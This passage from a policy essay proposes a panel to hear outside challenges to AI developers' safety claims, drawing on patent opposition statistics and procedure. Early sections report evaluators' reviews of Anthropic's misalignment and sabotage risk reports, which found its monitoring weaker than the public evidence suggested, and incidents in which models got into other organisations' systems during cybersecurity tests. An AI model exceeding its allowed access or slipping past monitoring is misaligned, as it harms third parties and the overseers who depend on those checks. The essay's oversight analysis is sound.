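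Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. If the risk is low because a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the claim could stop being true as soon as a more capable model succeeds it.

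Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that one safeguard, Anthropic's monitoring, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version could have argued that its evidence was thin, but would not have known about these examples.

The private version of another section was also less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company acknowledged the real figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR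 again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive much deeper access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

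The deeper access produced findings that were harder for readers to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings relied on the redacted material.

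In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on expert judgments that nobody else can inspect. She argues that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still young and that people cannot develop safety standards from opaque verdicts. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A panel with legal powers would keep its access even if a developer disliked its rulings, but it would still need the rules on conflicts of interest described earlier.

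A company preparing records for an outsider can also find facts it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A developer assembling evidence for a challenge might similarly discover that its published figure is wrong.

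### Claims about Mythos, checked from public data

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described a "leap" in its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, so most outsiders could not test the claim themselves. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the claim from public evidence two months later.

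Epoch AI, a research group, treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate claims. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This was good evidence of a real jump, although many scores came from developers' own publications.

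The review also explained why some sceptics had seen no jump. Both sides' numbers were accurate, but the sceptics had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about equally capable, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. On some tests, the models also scored too close to the maximum to be told apart.

Epoch AI could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was at finding software flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the organisations may have found more because they looked harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Separating ability from effort would require testing Mythos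 Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget, and anyone running that test would need access to both models.

The three reviews compare as follows:

| Review | Evidence available | What reviewers could establish | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues on DeepMind | Published safety case and a little contact with the company | Key terms were undefined and one premise had weak support | Whether the model could cause severe harm |
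| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic | Internal risk report | Monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested | Whether the models were free of dangerous misalignment |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | Public test scores, flaw counts and users' reports | The model was much better at exploiting flaws | How much better it was at finding them on a fixed budget |

Internal access helped most with facts about the company's own safeguards. Reviewers still had to use judgment, and METR's reviewers remained unsure even after reading documents that no ordinary challenger would see.

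### Four ways to handle confidential evidence

A panel could decide every case using only public evidence. This takes few resources and suits disputes about wording, such as the one over OpenAI's table row. In the chemist's case, however, the developer could keep an unrealistic test hidden, and customers would learn very little from a ruling against her.

The panel could instead read the developer's file in private. This protects secrets well, but the panel hears only the developer's explanation of the file. The chemist might see within minutes that the "disguised" requests barely hid their purpose, while a statistician on the panel might not.

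When a challenger cannot be shown confidential evidence, a vetted expert could examine it on the challenger's behalf. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence on behalf of the person it concerns. After seeing it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission, and so may be unable to ask questions that only that person could answer.

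The European Commission uses a more flexible method in merger cases. It sets up a data room where a company's outside advisers can study other firms' confidential figures, but they can take away only a report that officials have cleared. In an AI challenge, the chemist could give her expert questions before the expert opens the file, and later receive cleared answers. The panel should approve the expert. The developer should be able to object to a particular person, for instance because they work for a rival, but not to the use of an expert.

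The last option is to have a neutral laboratory repeat the disputed test. Government institutes already do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests on Claude Mythos Preview and found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Epoch AI notes that the model completed the whole attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts, while no other model the institute tested completed it.

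The laboratory would have to write new requests that fit the description in the register. Resending the developer's original 2,000 requests would only check its count, but the chemist objects to how it chose them. Both sides should comment on the design before anyone sees results. The developer must also keep the registered model and filter working until the case ends so that the laboratory can test them.

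| Option | Trade secrets | Dangerous information | Cost and likely added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence only | No exposure | No new exposure | Very low; none |
| File seen by the panel | Low risk | Low risk if few people read it | Low; about a week |
| Vetted expert for the challenger | Some risk, mainly from ties to rivals | Some risk, so the expert may need a background check | Moderate; two to three weeks |
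| Rerun by a neutral laboratory | Low risk if the laboratory needs no training details | Highest, because the test may produce new harmful answers | High; four to eight weeks |

A panel should use the least burdensome option that can settle the dispute. In the chemist's case, the vetted expert should read the file first. If the developer sent only plain requests, the expert's report could end the case within weeks. The panel should order a new test only if the file looks sound and still conflicts with her results.

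Trade secrets and dangerous information also need different rules, though neither justifies keeping evidence from everyone involved in the ruling. A trade secret is mainly harmful if a competitor learns it, so an expert with no ties to competitors can usually read it. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but the panel rarely needs to read one, because three qualified chemists can grade the model's replies and give the panel only their grades.

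The panel, not the developer, should decide what to redact from a ruling. It should publish the test method, the counts and the reasons for each redaction, and say whether its conclusion depends on sealed evidence. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A panel should also ask for both, since only someone who has seen both can judge whether the public version misleads. These steps would not fully satisfy Cotra, but readers would know which parts of a ruling they had to take on trust.

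### Legal protection for good-faith testers

A developer could close the chemist's account or threaten to sue her, because developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Automated monitoring could also mistake her for a terrorist if she sends 300 requests for help with a nerve agent.

American law only partly protects challengers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court read the law narrowly, ruling that a police officer who took a bribe to search a database had not broken it, because he was entitled to use that database for his work. The ruling makes it harder to treat a breach of terms of use as a crime, but the Court left some questions open. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind private companies,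 and it is unclear whether asking a chatbot about chemistry counts as security research.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to close their accounts without a fair and independent review. A voluntary promise would help, but a developer could withdraw it when a damaging result appeared. Where a law creates the challenge procedure, that law should include both protections.

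In return, testers should use their own accounts, stay out of other people's systems and data, send no more requests than they need, store harmful answers securely and tell the developer before publishing anything dangerous. The four incidents that Anthropic reported show why other people's systems need separate protection. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error connected the models to the open internet even though they had been told they were in a simulation. Testers should still have to pay for such damage to other people's systems, even if their motives were good.

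Testers could register with the panel's office before they start. The office should keep the list secret and confirm a tester's status only if the developer flags the account. A developer that had the list in advance could apply a stricter filter to those accounts and pass a test it would fail on ordinary users' accounts.

### When a panel may infer that withheld evidence is unfavourable

A developer may still refuse to show its records to anyone. A refusal is much stronger evidence against the claim if the panel offered confidential access, because the developer can no longer give secrecy as its reason. In the earlier example, a refusal raised the probability that the claim was unsound from 46% to about 90%. Now suppose that developers could disclose their records only by publishing them. They might refuse in 80% of cases where the claim is unsound, but also in 60% of cases where it is sound,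 because developers have secrets to protect in both cases. A refusal would then raise the probability only to about 53%.

The panel should draw an unfavourable inference only if:

- it ordered the developer to produce specific evidence that bears on the disputed point;
- the developer has that evidence, or had a duty to keep it;
- the panel offered a confidential way to produce it;
- the developer gave no good reason for refusing.

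Trade officials already use a similar rule. When the US Commerce Department investigates whether foreign companies are selling goods at unfairly low prices, much of the evidence is in the companies' accounts. If a company does not cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may rely on available facts that are unfavorable to the company.

In US federal courts, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. A panel hearing a challenge to an AI claim should likewise presume that lost records were unfavourable only if the developer destroyed them deliberately. A developer that loses records by accident may still fail to meet its burden of proof and lose the case, but the panel should not treat the accident as a sign of dishonesty.

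The inference should cover only the missing evidence. If the developer refuses to show its 2,000 requests, the panel may presume that they were easier than a determined attacker's, but not that the developer also misreported its results on other dangers. The panel also should not infer anything from redactions like those in METR's assessment, because METR had seen the evidence and Anthropic had withheld it only from the public.

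## Choosing the possible outcomes, and reading the success rates

After examining the developer's records, the panel has to decide what to do with the 99% claim. A patent office in the same position can cancel a claim, narrow it or leave it unchanged. Both patent systems publish how often each outcome occurs, but the percentages are easy to misread.

### Results of European oppositions

The EPO revokes about a third of the patents that opponents challenge, narrows about a third and upholds about a third unchanged. It gave this split in its quality report for 2023, and wrote in its report for 2025 that the proportions have been consistent over the years.

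More exact figures are less reliable than they look. For 2023, Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives 38% revoked, 32% amended and 30% upheld unchanged. *UPC Fact Check* (Hütt and Wuttke, 2025) gives 36%, 43% and 21% for the same year. Both cite the EPO and nearly agree on revocations, but they differ by nine points on the share of patents upheld unchanged.

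The revocation rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the patents. It reached 41% in 2021 and fell back to 33% in 2022. The EPO attributes the spike to the pandemic, because in 2020 it had finished only a limited number of the most straightforward cases.

### How American results change with the denominator

In the United States, 1,470 petitions reached an outcome in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them IPRs. Rothwell Figg's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*, a law firm's summary of the official data, reports that the office refused 644 of them and that 368 settled. Another 71 ended because the owner conceded or the board dismissed the case. The board issued final written decisions in the remaining 387, finding every claim unpatentable in 250, some claims in 75 and none in 62.

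The patent board invalidated every challenged claim in 250 cases, which is 65% of the 387 cases it decided and 17% of the 1,470 petitions. Both percentages are correct, so a patent owner could cite the first to complain about the board, and a challenger could cite the second in reply.

Counting patents or individual claims gives further answers:

| What is counted | Period | Share found unpatentable |
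|---|---|---|
| Petitions, all claims, out of every petition that ended | Fiscal 2025 | 17% |
| Petitions, all claims, out of final decisions | Fiscal 2025 | 65% |
| Petitions, at least one claim, out of final decisions | Fiscal 2025 | 84% |
| Challenged patents | Fiscal 2024 | 27% |
| Challenged claims | Fiscal 2024 | 30% |
| Claims that went to trial | Fiscal 2024 | 49% |
| Claims in final decisions | November 2025 to January 2026 | 77% |

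The patent figure comes from LexBlog, a legal news site. Each patent counts once, however many petitions challenge it. The office lists a patent under final decisions if it ever received one, so a patent that survived one petition and lost to another appears as one result.

The 2024 figures for claims come from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY24 End of Year Outcome Roundup*. The 49% is lower than the share in final decisions because many claims that went to trial never reached a final decision, for instance because the parties settled. In final decisions, the board has cancelled about 74% of claims since these reviews began, according to Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions*. In May 2026 the figure was about 71%, across 24 decisions (IIPLA's *PTAB Final Written Decisions in May 2026 Show 71% Claim Cancellation Rate*).

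Specialists make mistakes with denominators too. The EPO's Boards of Appeal revoked 418 patents in 2024. Hütt and Wuttke present this as 60% of the 696 appeals in which a board made a substantive decision, but they left out the appeals that the boards dismissed or sent back. The boards decided 1,320 opposition appeals on the merits that year, which makes the rate 32%, and closed 2,071 in all, which makes it 20%. As Mewburn Ellis points out, the dismissed appeals include those brought by opponents after the opposition division had upheld a patent unchanged. They also include appeals by owners whose patents the division had revoked, so none of the three percentages is the share of patents that were finally lost.

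An AI panel should therefore publish the counts at every stage: challenges filed, admitted, dropped, decided and successful.

### Why the rates do not apply to unchallenged claims

Suppose developers have registered 1,000 claims. Outsiders challenge 40 of them, and the panel changes or removes 28. Challengers succeed at least partly in 70% of cases, but the panel has corrected only 2.8% of all claims. The 960 unchallenged claims might all be sound or nearly all be wrong, and we can't tell which from the 70% success rate.

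Patent commentators often apply the success rate of challenges to all patents. Wilson Gunn suggests that a third of the patents the EPO grants are invalid, if its figures hold for all of them. IIPLA's *Innovation on Trial* carries the headline "PTAB Wipes Out 70% of Patents", but the 70% is the share of final decisions that invalidated all the challenged claims. In Europe, opponents contest 2.1% of patents and about two-thirds of those lose some or all of their protection, so oppositions correct roughly 1.4% of the patents granted.

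Patent challenges that reach a decision are selected in ways that both raise and lower the success rate. Challengers look for patents they can beat, which raises it. They also choose valuable patents, whose owners spend more on defending them, which tends to lower it. Owners facing a strong challenge often settle, which removes likely wins for the challenger, while screening on the merits removes likely losses.

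The choice of target may affect how often challenges succeed. At the Unified Patent Court, which 18 EU countries share, 44% of patents survived unchanged when a company that the owner had sued attacked the patent in response (39 cases), compared with 26% when the challenger started the case (19 cases), according to Hütt and Wuttke. In the first situation, the owner has picked the patent, presumably one it trusts. With so few cases, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

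The EPO's random audits avoid this selection problem. They found possible validity faults in 11.2% of patents about to be granted in 2025, whereas two-thirds of opposed patents are revoked or amended. Selection explains some of the difference. Bristows' *Transparency in the quality of European patents* also attributes it to the EPO auditing its own work, arguably without an opponent's motivation and resources to prove a patent invalid.

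### Henkel and Zischka's estimate

Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka, of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), tried to estimate what share of active German patents would be invalidated if someone sued over a random sample of them (TUM, *Why most patents are invalid*). Between 2010 and 2012, Germany's Federal Patent Court completely invalidated 45% of the patents it ruled on and partly invalidated another 33%.

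Fewer than half of German invalidity suits reach a ruling, and Henkel, in *Why most patents are invalid*, argues that those that do involve the more robust patents. If so, the court's rate understates the problem. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 305 rulings from those three years, and it predicted that about 83% of randomly drawn patents would lose at least part of their protection if the court ruled on them.

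There are good reasons to doubt the 83%. Every ruling in the model concerned a patent that somebody thought worth a lawsuit. The model can adjust for differences recorded in the data, which may include a patent's age or field, but not for other reasons people left the remaining patents unchallenged. The figure also counts a patent that lost one minor claim the same as a patent that lost everything. Henkel and Zischka's summary of their study, *Why most patents are invalid* (2015), suggests treating each partial invalidation as half a win for each side. On that basis, challengers won about 62% of the decided cases (45% plus half of 33%).

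IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) reports an objection by the patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann that the study leaves out companies that never contest the patent. Only about half of the companies sued for infringement in Germany file an invalidity claim, and he infers that the others think the patent is valid. Suppose owners sue 100 companies, 50 contest the patent and 10 of those patents survive intact. Counting the 50 uncontested patents as valid raises the survival rate from 20% to 60%, the figure he reaches.

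Hüttermann's adjustment is weak as well. He admits that the number of cases he added is somewhat arbitrary, and IPKat notes that a company may believe a patent is invalid but prefer to argue that it did not infringe. It may also settle because contesting the patent costs too much. The two estimates differ mainly in whether the lack of a challenge is taken as uninformative or as agreement that the patent is valid, and neither side had rulings on uncontested patents.

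An AI panel could get that evidence directly by drawing 50 unchallenged entries at random from the register each year and paying an outside team to attack them with the same access to records as a real challenger. If five of the 50 failed, the best estimate would be that about 96 of the 960 unchallenged claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 210. That range is wide, but much narrower than any that a success rate can provide. Fifty full reviews would be expensive, so a small panel might start with the claims that developers used to justify a release.

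Henkel and Zischka also propose that patent offices demand a larger inventive step before granting a patent than courts do when they test it later. The extra margin would allow for the patent offices' mistakes. The strict pass mark in the chemist's register entry provides a similar margin.

### Narrowing a claim

An owner who claimed too much can amend the claim to keep the part that the evidence supports, such as the cup with a silicone valve when the old catalogue shows only a cork one.

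Amendments like this are common in Europe, as the results above show, and rare in the United States. By the end of January 2026, the US board had accepted 693 substitute claims across all its IPRs and rejected 3,745, an acceptance rate of about 16%. From November 2025 through January 2026 alone, it cancelled 1,346 claims in IPRs and post-grant reviews.

European patent owners can offer a ranked list of fallback wordings, and the opposition division works down the list to the first one it can accept. Just Patent Law's *T 0123/23* (2025) describes an appeal in which the owner submitted eighteen versions. An American owner has a right to only one motion to amend and usually cannot collect damages for infringement before a substantial change to the claim, so an amendment may be of little use in the lawsuit that led to the IPR.

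American patents get narrower in another way, when the board cancels some claims and keeps others. This happened in 27 of the 118 final decisions from November 2025 to January 2026. If the board cancels the claim to any tipping valve and keeps the claim to a silicone valve, the owner ends up with much the same patent as after a European amendment. The owner must have written the narrower claim in advance.

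For AI claims, the European approach is better. Test results often support part of a claim, and removing the whole claim would leave customers knowing less. But long lists of fallback amendments take time to examine, and the EPO has had to run workshops on handling them. A developer that can always amend its claim later also has little reason to be careful at the start. It could publish a figure of 99.9%, wait to see if anyone objects, and then amend it to 95%.

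Limiting developers to three fallback wordings, all submitted with their main response, would control the workload. To discourage overclaiming, the register should continue to show the original sentence beside the new one, and the panel should count every forced rewording as a successful challenge in its statistics.

### Five rulings for an AI panel

| Ruling | When to use it | What the register shows |
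|---|---|---|
| Upheld | The challenger raised no serious doubt, or the developer answered it | The claim, with a link to the ruling |
| Reworded | The evidence supports a narrower or weaker claim | The new wording, the old wording and the result that forced the change |
| Marked unproven | The developer lacks adequate evidence, but nobody has shown that the claim is false | The claim, with the label and a list of what is missing |
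| Withdrawn | The claim is more likely false than true, and no useful narrower version survives | The claim struck through but still readable, with the reasons |
| Referred to a regulator | There are signs of deliberate deception, a broken legal duty or immediate danger | A note of the referral, beside one of the other four rulings |

In the chemist's case, suppose a neutral laboratory sends the model 1,000 plain requests and 1,000 disguised ones, and that 4 of the plain requests and 200 of the disguised ones get usable help. The developer cannot keep its claim, but the result for plain requests is good evidence for a narrower claim about them. If the filter's true block rate for plain requests were exactly 99%, it would let through four or fewer of the 1,000 about 3% of the time.

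The panel could approve "At least 99% of single plain requests for help with making a nerve agent get no usable help", but it should also require a second sentence saying that 20% of the disguised requests in the test succeeded. Without that sentence, a reader might assume that the filter had never failed. The developer gives up nothing by deleting the word "disguised", unlike a patent owner who narrows a claim, because competitors can then use whatever the patent no longer covers.

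A ruling of "upheld" should mean only that this challenge to the claim failed. A developer should not be allowed to advertise the ruling as a certificate of safety, because a later challenger may have better evidence.

"Unproven" also needs a limit, because a panel that dislikes conflict could use it to avoid hard decisions. The panel should have to name the missing evidence and give the developer a deadline to supply it, perhaps 60 days, after which the claim counts as withdrawn. The label fits claims that the developer published without testing, or whose records it lost by accident. If the panel has enough evidence to find a claim false, it should rule it false rather than unproven.

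Under referral, the panel does not impose fines or orders itself. If the chemist's evidence showed that the developer knew about the 20% figure before it published the 99% figure, a California panel could send the file to the Attorney General, who can sue under SB 53. The developer would then have a court's protections before it paid any penalty.

### What happens to the deployed model

If the developer mentioned the 99% figure only in its publicity, a correction and a notice to business customers may be enough. They may not be enough if the developer also gave the figure as a reason for releasing the model, because correcting a sentence does not make the model safer.

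One option is to suspend the model automatically when a challenge to such a claim succeeds. That would protect the public fastest, but it would cut off hospitals and other users over a fault that might be easy to fix. It would also make losing so damaging that developers would fight every challenge to the end and publish as few figures as they could. The opposite option is to leave the model alone, but then the ruling would only change the record.

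A better rule is to give the developer 14 days to do one of three things:

- show that the release was justified without the failed claim;
- add a safeguard that restores the protection it had promised;
- restrict the dangerous function until it can do either.

In the nerve-agent case, the developer might block detailed questions about toxic chemistry from everyone except verified laboratories. If the developer doesn't act adequately, the panel should refer the case to the regulator, which can order a restriction or recall where the law allows. If the evidence points to a serious and immediate danger, the panel should refer the case on the day it finds out, before finishing its ruling.

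### Whether the claim stands during the case and on appeal

Patents generally stay in force while somebody is contesting them. The owner of a European patent can sue for infringement during an opposition, and an appeal suspends a revocation until the boards of appeal have decided. In the United States, a contested claim stays in force until any appeals are over. This protects owners from losing a right through a mistake at the first stage, but it puts competitors at risk of being held liable under an invalid patent. In Germany, for example, where different courts decide infringement and validity, a company can lose an infringement case over a patent that another court later cancels.

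An AI claim should also stay on the register during the first stage, marked as under challenge. Until the panel rules, the developer shouldn't use the claim to justify a new release unless it discloses the challenge in the same document. But any correction should take effect as soon as the panel rules, even if the developer appeals. Under the European rule, a developer could appeal to keep a false claim in place until the claim expired. A wrongly corrected developer faces some embarrassment for a few weeks, and the register can restore its claim. Fines and recalls are harder to undo, so they should normally wait for the appeal.

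Appeals change many European opposition results. In 2025 the EPO Boards of Appeal decided 1,236 opposition appeals on the merits, dismissing 445 and allowing 791 (64%) at least in part (*Annual Report of the Boards of Appeal 2025*, 2026). The share is 40% of all 1,978 opposition appeals that ended that year, including those the parties withdrew.

American appeals succeed much less often. In 2024 the Federal Circuit upheld the patent board in full in 184 of 219 decisions (84%), according to Mondaq's *Trending at the PTAB*. The average before that was about 74%. The court must accept the board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, whereas the EPO's boards have more freedom to reach their own view. That probably explains part of the gap, although the two sets of appellants also differ.

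The American standard is the better starting point for AI claims. Three new members of the panel should correct legal errors, unfair procedure and findings that the evidence cannot support, but not order another round of tests. With 14 days to appeal and 30 days to decide, a challenge filed on the day of publication could finish both stages within 164 days, even if the first ruling took the full 120, while the chemist's six-month entry was still live.

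The appeal members should also finish the case themselves whenever they can, instead of sending it back. The EPO's boards sent 147 cases back to the opposition divisions in 2025, about one in eight of those they decided on the merits. A second round is a nuisance for a patent with ten years left to run, but for an AI claim it would usually mean that the answer came too late to be useful.

Parties sometimes abandon an appeal once they know how it is likely to end. In 2025, appellants withdrew 411 European opposition appeals after the board had sent them its views on the substance. A patent owner who is the only appellant can withdraw and keep the narrower patent that the opposition division approved (Mathys & Squire, 2025). A developer should also be able to withdraw and let the first ruling stand. But the appeal members should publish any provisional opinion they have already sent, because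 it may matter to customers of other developers that use the same test.

### When the developer replaces the model

Some developers will release a new model before the panel rules. The EPO still hears oppositions to patents that have lapsed, since an owner may demand money for past infringement. An old AI claim can matter for longer than its model too, and the panel should continue the case if any of these is true:

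- people can still use the old model, including through other companies' products;
- the developer repeats the claim for the new model or relies on the same test;
- a customer or public body made a decision that depended on the claim and is still in effect.

Models with downloadable weights will nearly always meet the first condition, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

If the developer reuses the claim, the challenge should carry over to the new entry without a new fee or admission decision. Under this rule, if a developer relies on its evaluations of an earlier model, as Google first did for Deep Think, any pending challenge to those evaluations would also apply to the new model. The developer could avoid this by testing the new model and registering the result.

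If none of the conditions applies, the panel should close the case and record the claim as "unresolved, model replaced". It should still reimburse the chemist's costs up to the cap, since she did not choose the release date. It should also publish how many of each developer's cases end this way, so that readers can spot a developer that regularly replaces models just before a ruling.

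## Preventing strategic abuse

Some people challenge a patent because they can gain from the challenge whether or not the patent is valid. A large company may want to wear down a smaller one, and an investor may want the patent owner's share price to fall. Patent offices have faced several such schemes, and their remedies have often hurt honest challengers too.

### Repeat petitions

Each petition for inter partes review (IPR) forces the patent owner to prepare a new response and new expert evidence. C4IP calculates that defending three petitions through a hearing costs about $1 million at the median rate. Using petitions to harass a patent owner is also expensive for the challenger. In the survey of lawyers that C4IP cites, six in ten respondents said filing costs about as much as defending, and the rest put the cost of filing at a median of 77% of the cost of defending.

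USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study Simplified Inter Partes Review (IPR) Analysis Addendum* (2025) covers every IPR petition from September 2012 to September 2024. It found that 54.4% of them targeted a patent that also faced other petitions, and that 35.3% were follow-on challenges, filed after an earlier petition against the same patent.

The 54.4% figure is easy to misread because it counts petitions rather than patents. If challengers filed one petition against each of 72 patents, two against each of 18 and three against each of 10, 66 of the 138 petitions (48%) would be against patents that faced more than one, but only 28 of the 100 patents would have faced more than one. Sterne Kessler's law firm note *IP Hot Topic Multiple AIA Petitions Clarifying the Terminology* points out that the figure also includes the first petition against a patent if anyone files a second, even an unrelated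 company.

The lawyer Kit Crumbley, quoted by Bracewell (2025), argued that patent owners mainly want to know the share of patents. USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study (FY 2021–FY 2022 Update)* found that 72% of challenged patents faced only one petition in fiscal year 2022.

A better sign of abuse is a petitioner that files again after seeing how its first attempt went. The patent office counts a second petition as "serial" if the same petitioner files it more than 90 days after the first. In 2016 and 2017, the patent board said it would consider whether the petitioner knew of its new evidence when it first filed and whether it had seen the owner's response before refiling. Serial filings fell from 99 in fiscal year 2015 to 17 in 2022, and only three of the 2022 filings led to a trial. C4IP also cites a 2018 study that found 56% of Apple's petitions challenged claims Apple had already challenged,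 but this is weak evidence about later years.

Some second petitions are reasonable. A patent may have too many claims to cover in one 14,000-word petition, or the owner may start suing over claims that the first petition did not contest. Patent Progress (2023), a site run by a technology industry association, calls a new petition in that situation "completely justified". An owner that sues five companies should also expect more than one of them to challenge the patent.

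### What a ban on repeat challenges would cost

The patent office's proposed rule would protect a claim from all further inter partes reviews (IPRs) once it has survived a challenge. In the Federal Register's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2025), the office argues that a patent with a 70% chance of surviving one review has less than a 50% chance of surviving two (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

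That calculation assumes the two reviews are independent. Two panels that read the same patent and the same old catalogue will usually agree, so the patent's chance of surviving both is probably higher than calculated. If the second challenger brings a better catalogue, the patent should be at greater risk.

According to law firm Mintz's analysis *The PTAB Pendulum Swings Further*, the proposed ban would apply even if there were new evidence or an earlier challenger had failed to appeal. One careless petition could therefore protect a bad patent from all later petitions, and the patent's owner might even arrange such a petition through a friendly company. Carrano and colleagues expect companies to rush to file first to keep control of the case. A company sued later would have to meet the higher standard of proof in court or request a reexamination in which it could take no further part.

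Supporters and opponents have both lobbied hard over the rule. The White House agency reviewing it held dozens of meetings with them, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. Unified Patents, which depends on access to IPRs, reports that Coke Morgan Stewart, who designed the 2025 system of discretionary refusals, left the patent office in July 2026 to lobby for C4IP.

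Estoppel is a narrower remedy because in the US it binds only the losing petitioner and closely connected parties. Some petitioners avoid it in court by relying on a physical product almost identical to the document they used before the board.

An AI panel's decision should likewise bind only the losing challenger and its backers. For companies, estoppel can bar every objection they reasonably could have raised, as in the US. For researchers and nonprofits, it should bar only the objections they did raise, because they may not be able to afford broader testing. The chemist, for example, could not afford to test her 300 nerve-agent requests in every language.

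Other people should remain free to challenge the same claim with new evidence. This creates some risk for developers, because a sound claim with a 10% chance of wrongly losing each challenge has a 41% chance of losing at least one of five independent challenges. The panel can reduce that risk by combining challenges to the same register entry into one case, as the European Patent Office does with oppositions to the same patent.

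Estoppel should bind developers too. If a panel strikes down the 99% claim, the developer should need new test results before publishing it again.

### OpenSky v. VLSI

In March 2021, a Texas jury ordered Intel to pay VLSI Technology about $2.2 billion for infringing two chip patents. Intel had earlier tried to challenge both patents through inter partes review (IPR), but the patent office refused to review them because a trial was approaching. Within weeks of the verdict, someone set up OpenSky Industries, a company with no chip business. OpenSky petitioned against one of the patents, copying much of Intel's petition and reusing the statement of Intel's expert. Intel later joined the case.

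OpenSky tried to get money from both sides. It asked Intel to pay for its work on the case, and it offered to help VLSI defeat the challenge in return for payment. Under that offer, OpenSky would not have produced the expert for questioning, which could have made the expert's evidence unusable.

Kathi Vidal, then the office's Director, found in October 2022 that OpenSky had abused the process. She reduced OpenSky to a silent role and put Intel in charge of the challenge. In December, she removed OpenSky from the case. She also removed Patent Quality Assurance, which had challenged the other patent and which she found had behaved similarly. She later reinstated both (RPX, *Vidal Reinstates Sanctioned PTAB Petitioners in VLSI IPRs*) but ordered OpenSky to pay some of VLSI's costs. The final award was $413,264.15 (USPTO, 2023).

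Vidal let the OpenSky case continue because the petition itself was strong. The board later invalidated both patents, according to RPX's *Full Federal Circuit Declines to Revisit VLSI Verdict Reversal* (2024). Ending the cases would have punished the abuse but left two invalid patents in force.

Neither OpenSky nor VLSI accepted the outcome. VLSI argued that the sanctions had, if anything, rewarded the misconduct (Kass, 2024, *VLSI Urges Fed. Circ. To Punish OpenSky After Vidal Didn't*). OpenSky argues on appeal that no statute lets the Director award legal fees and that the law protects a reasonable petition (Fed Circuit Blog, *OpenSky Industries, LLC v. VLSI Technology LLC*).

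In May 2026, appeal judges suggested that they might have no power to review the sanctions against OpenSky (Kass, *Fed. Circ. Doubts Ability To Review Sanctions From VLSI Saga*, 2026). In June, OpenSky was still asking the court to cancel the award (Bloomberg Government, *VLSI Patent Challenger’s $413,000 Sanction Scrutinized on Appeal*, 2026).

The award was less than 0.02% of the verdict that OpenSky hoped to profit from. An award that small might not deter the next company, especially as it took more than two years from the petition to set the amount. It would be better to ensure that a challenger has nothing to sell.

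### Settlement and withdrawal

According to the USPTO, between 26% and 32% of the IPR and post-grant review cases that concluded in fiscal years 2022 to 2025 ended in settlement, compared with 14% in the nine months to June 2026. The share fell partly because the office refused more petitions and counts each refusal as a concluded case.

These figures do not show how common extortion is. Most petitioners are also fighting the patent owner in court, and a single deal often settles both disputes. The parties must file their agreement with the patent office but can ask for it to be kept confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether the owner paid the challenger to stop.

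The EPO can continue a case after an opponent withdraws, which makes paying the opponent to withdraw less useful to the patent owner. But if the opponent lost at first and is the only party appealing, its withdrawal ends the appeal at once, so the owner could still pay it to abandon a strong appeal.

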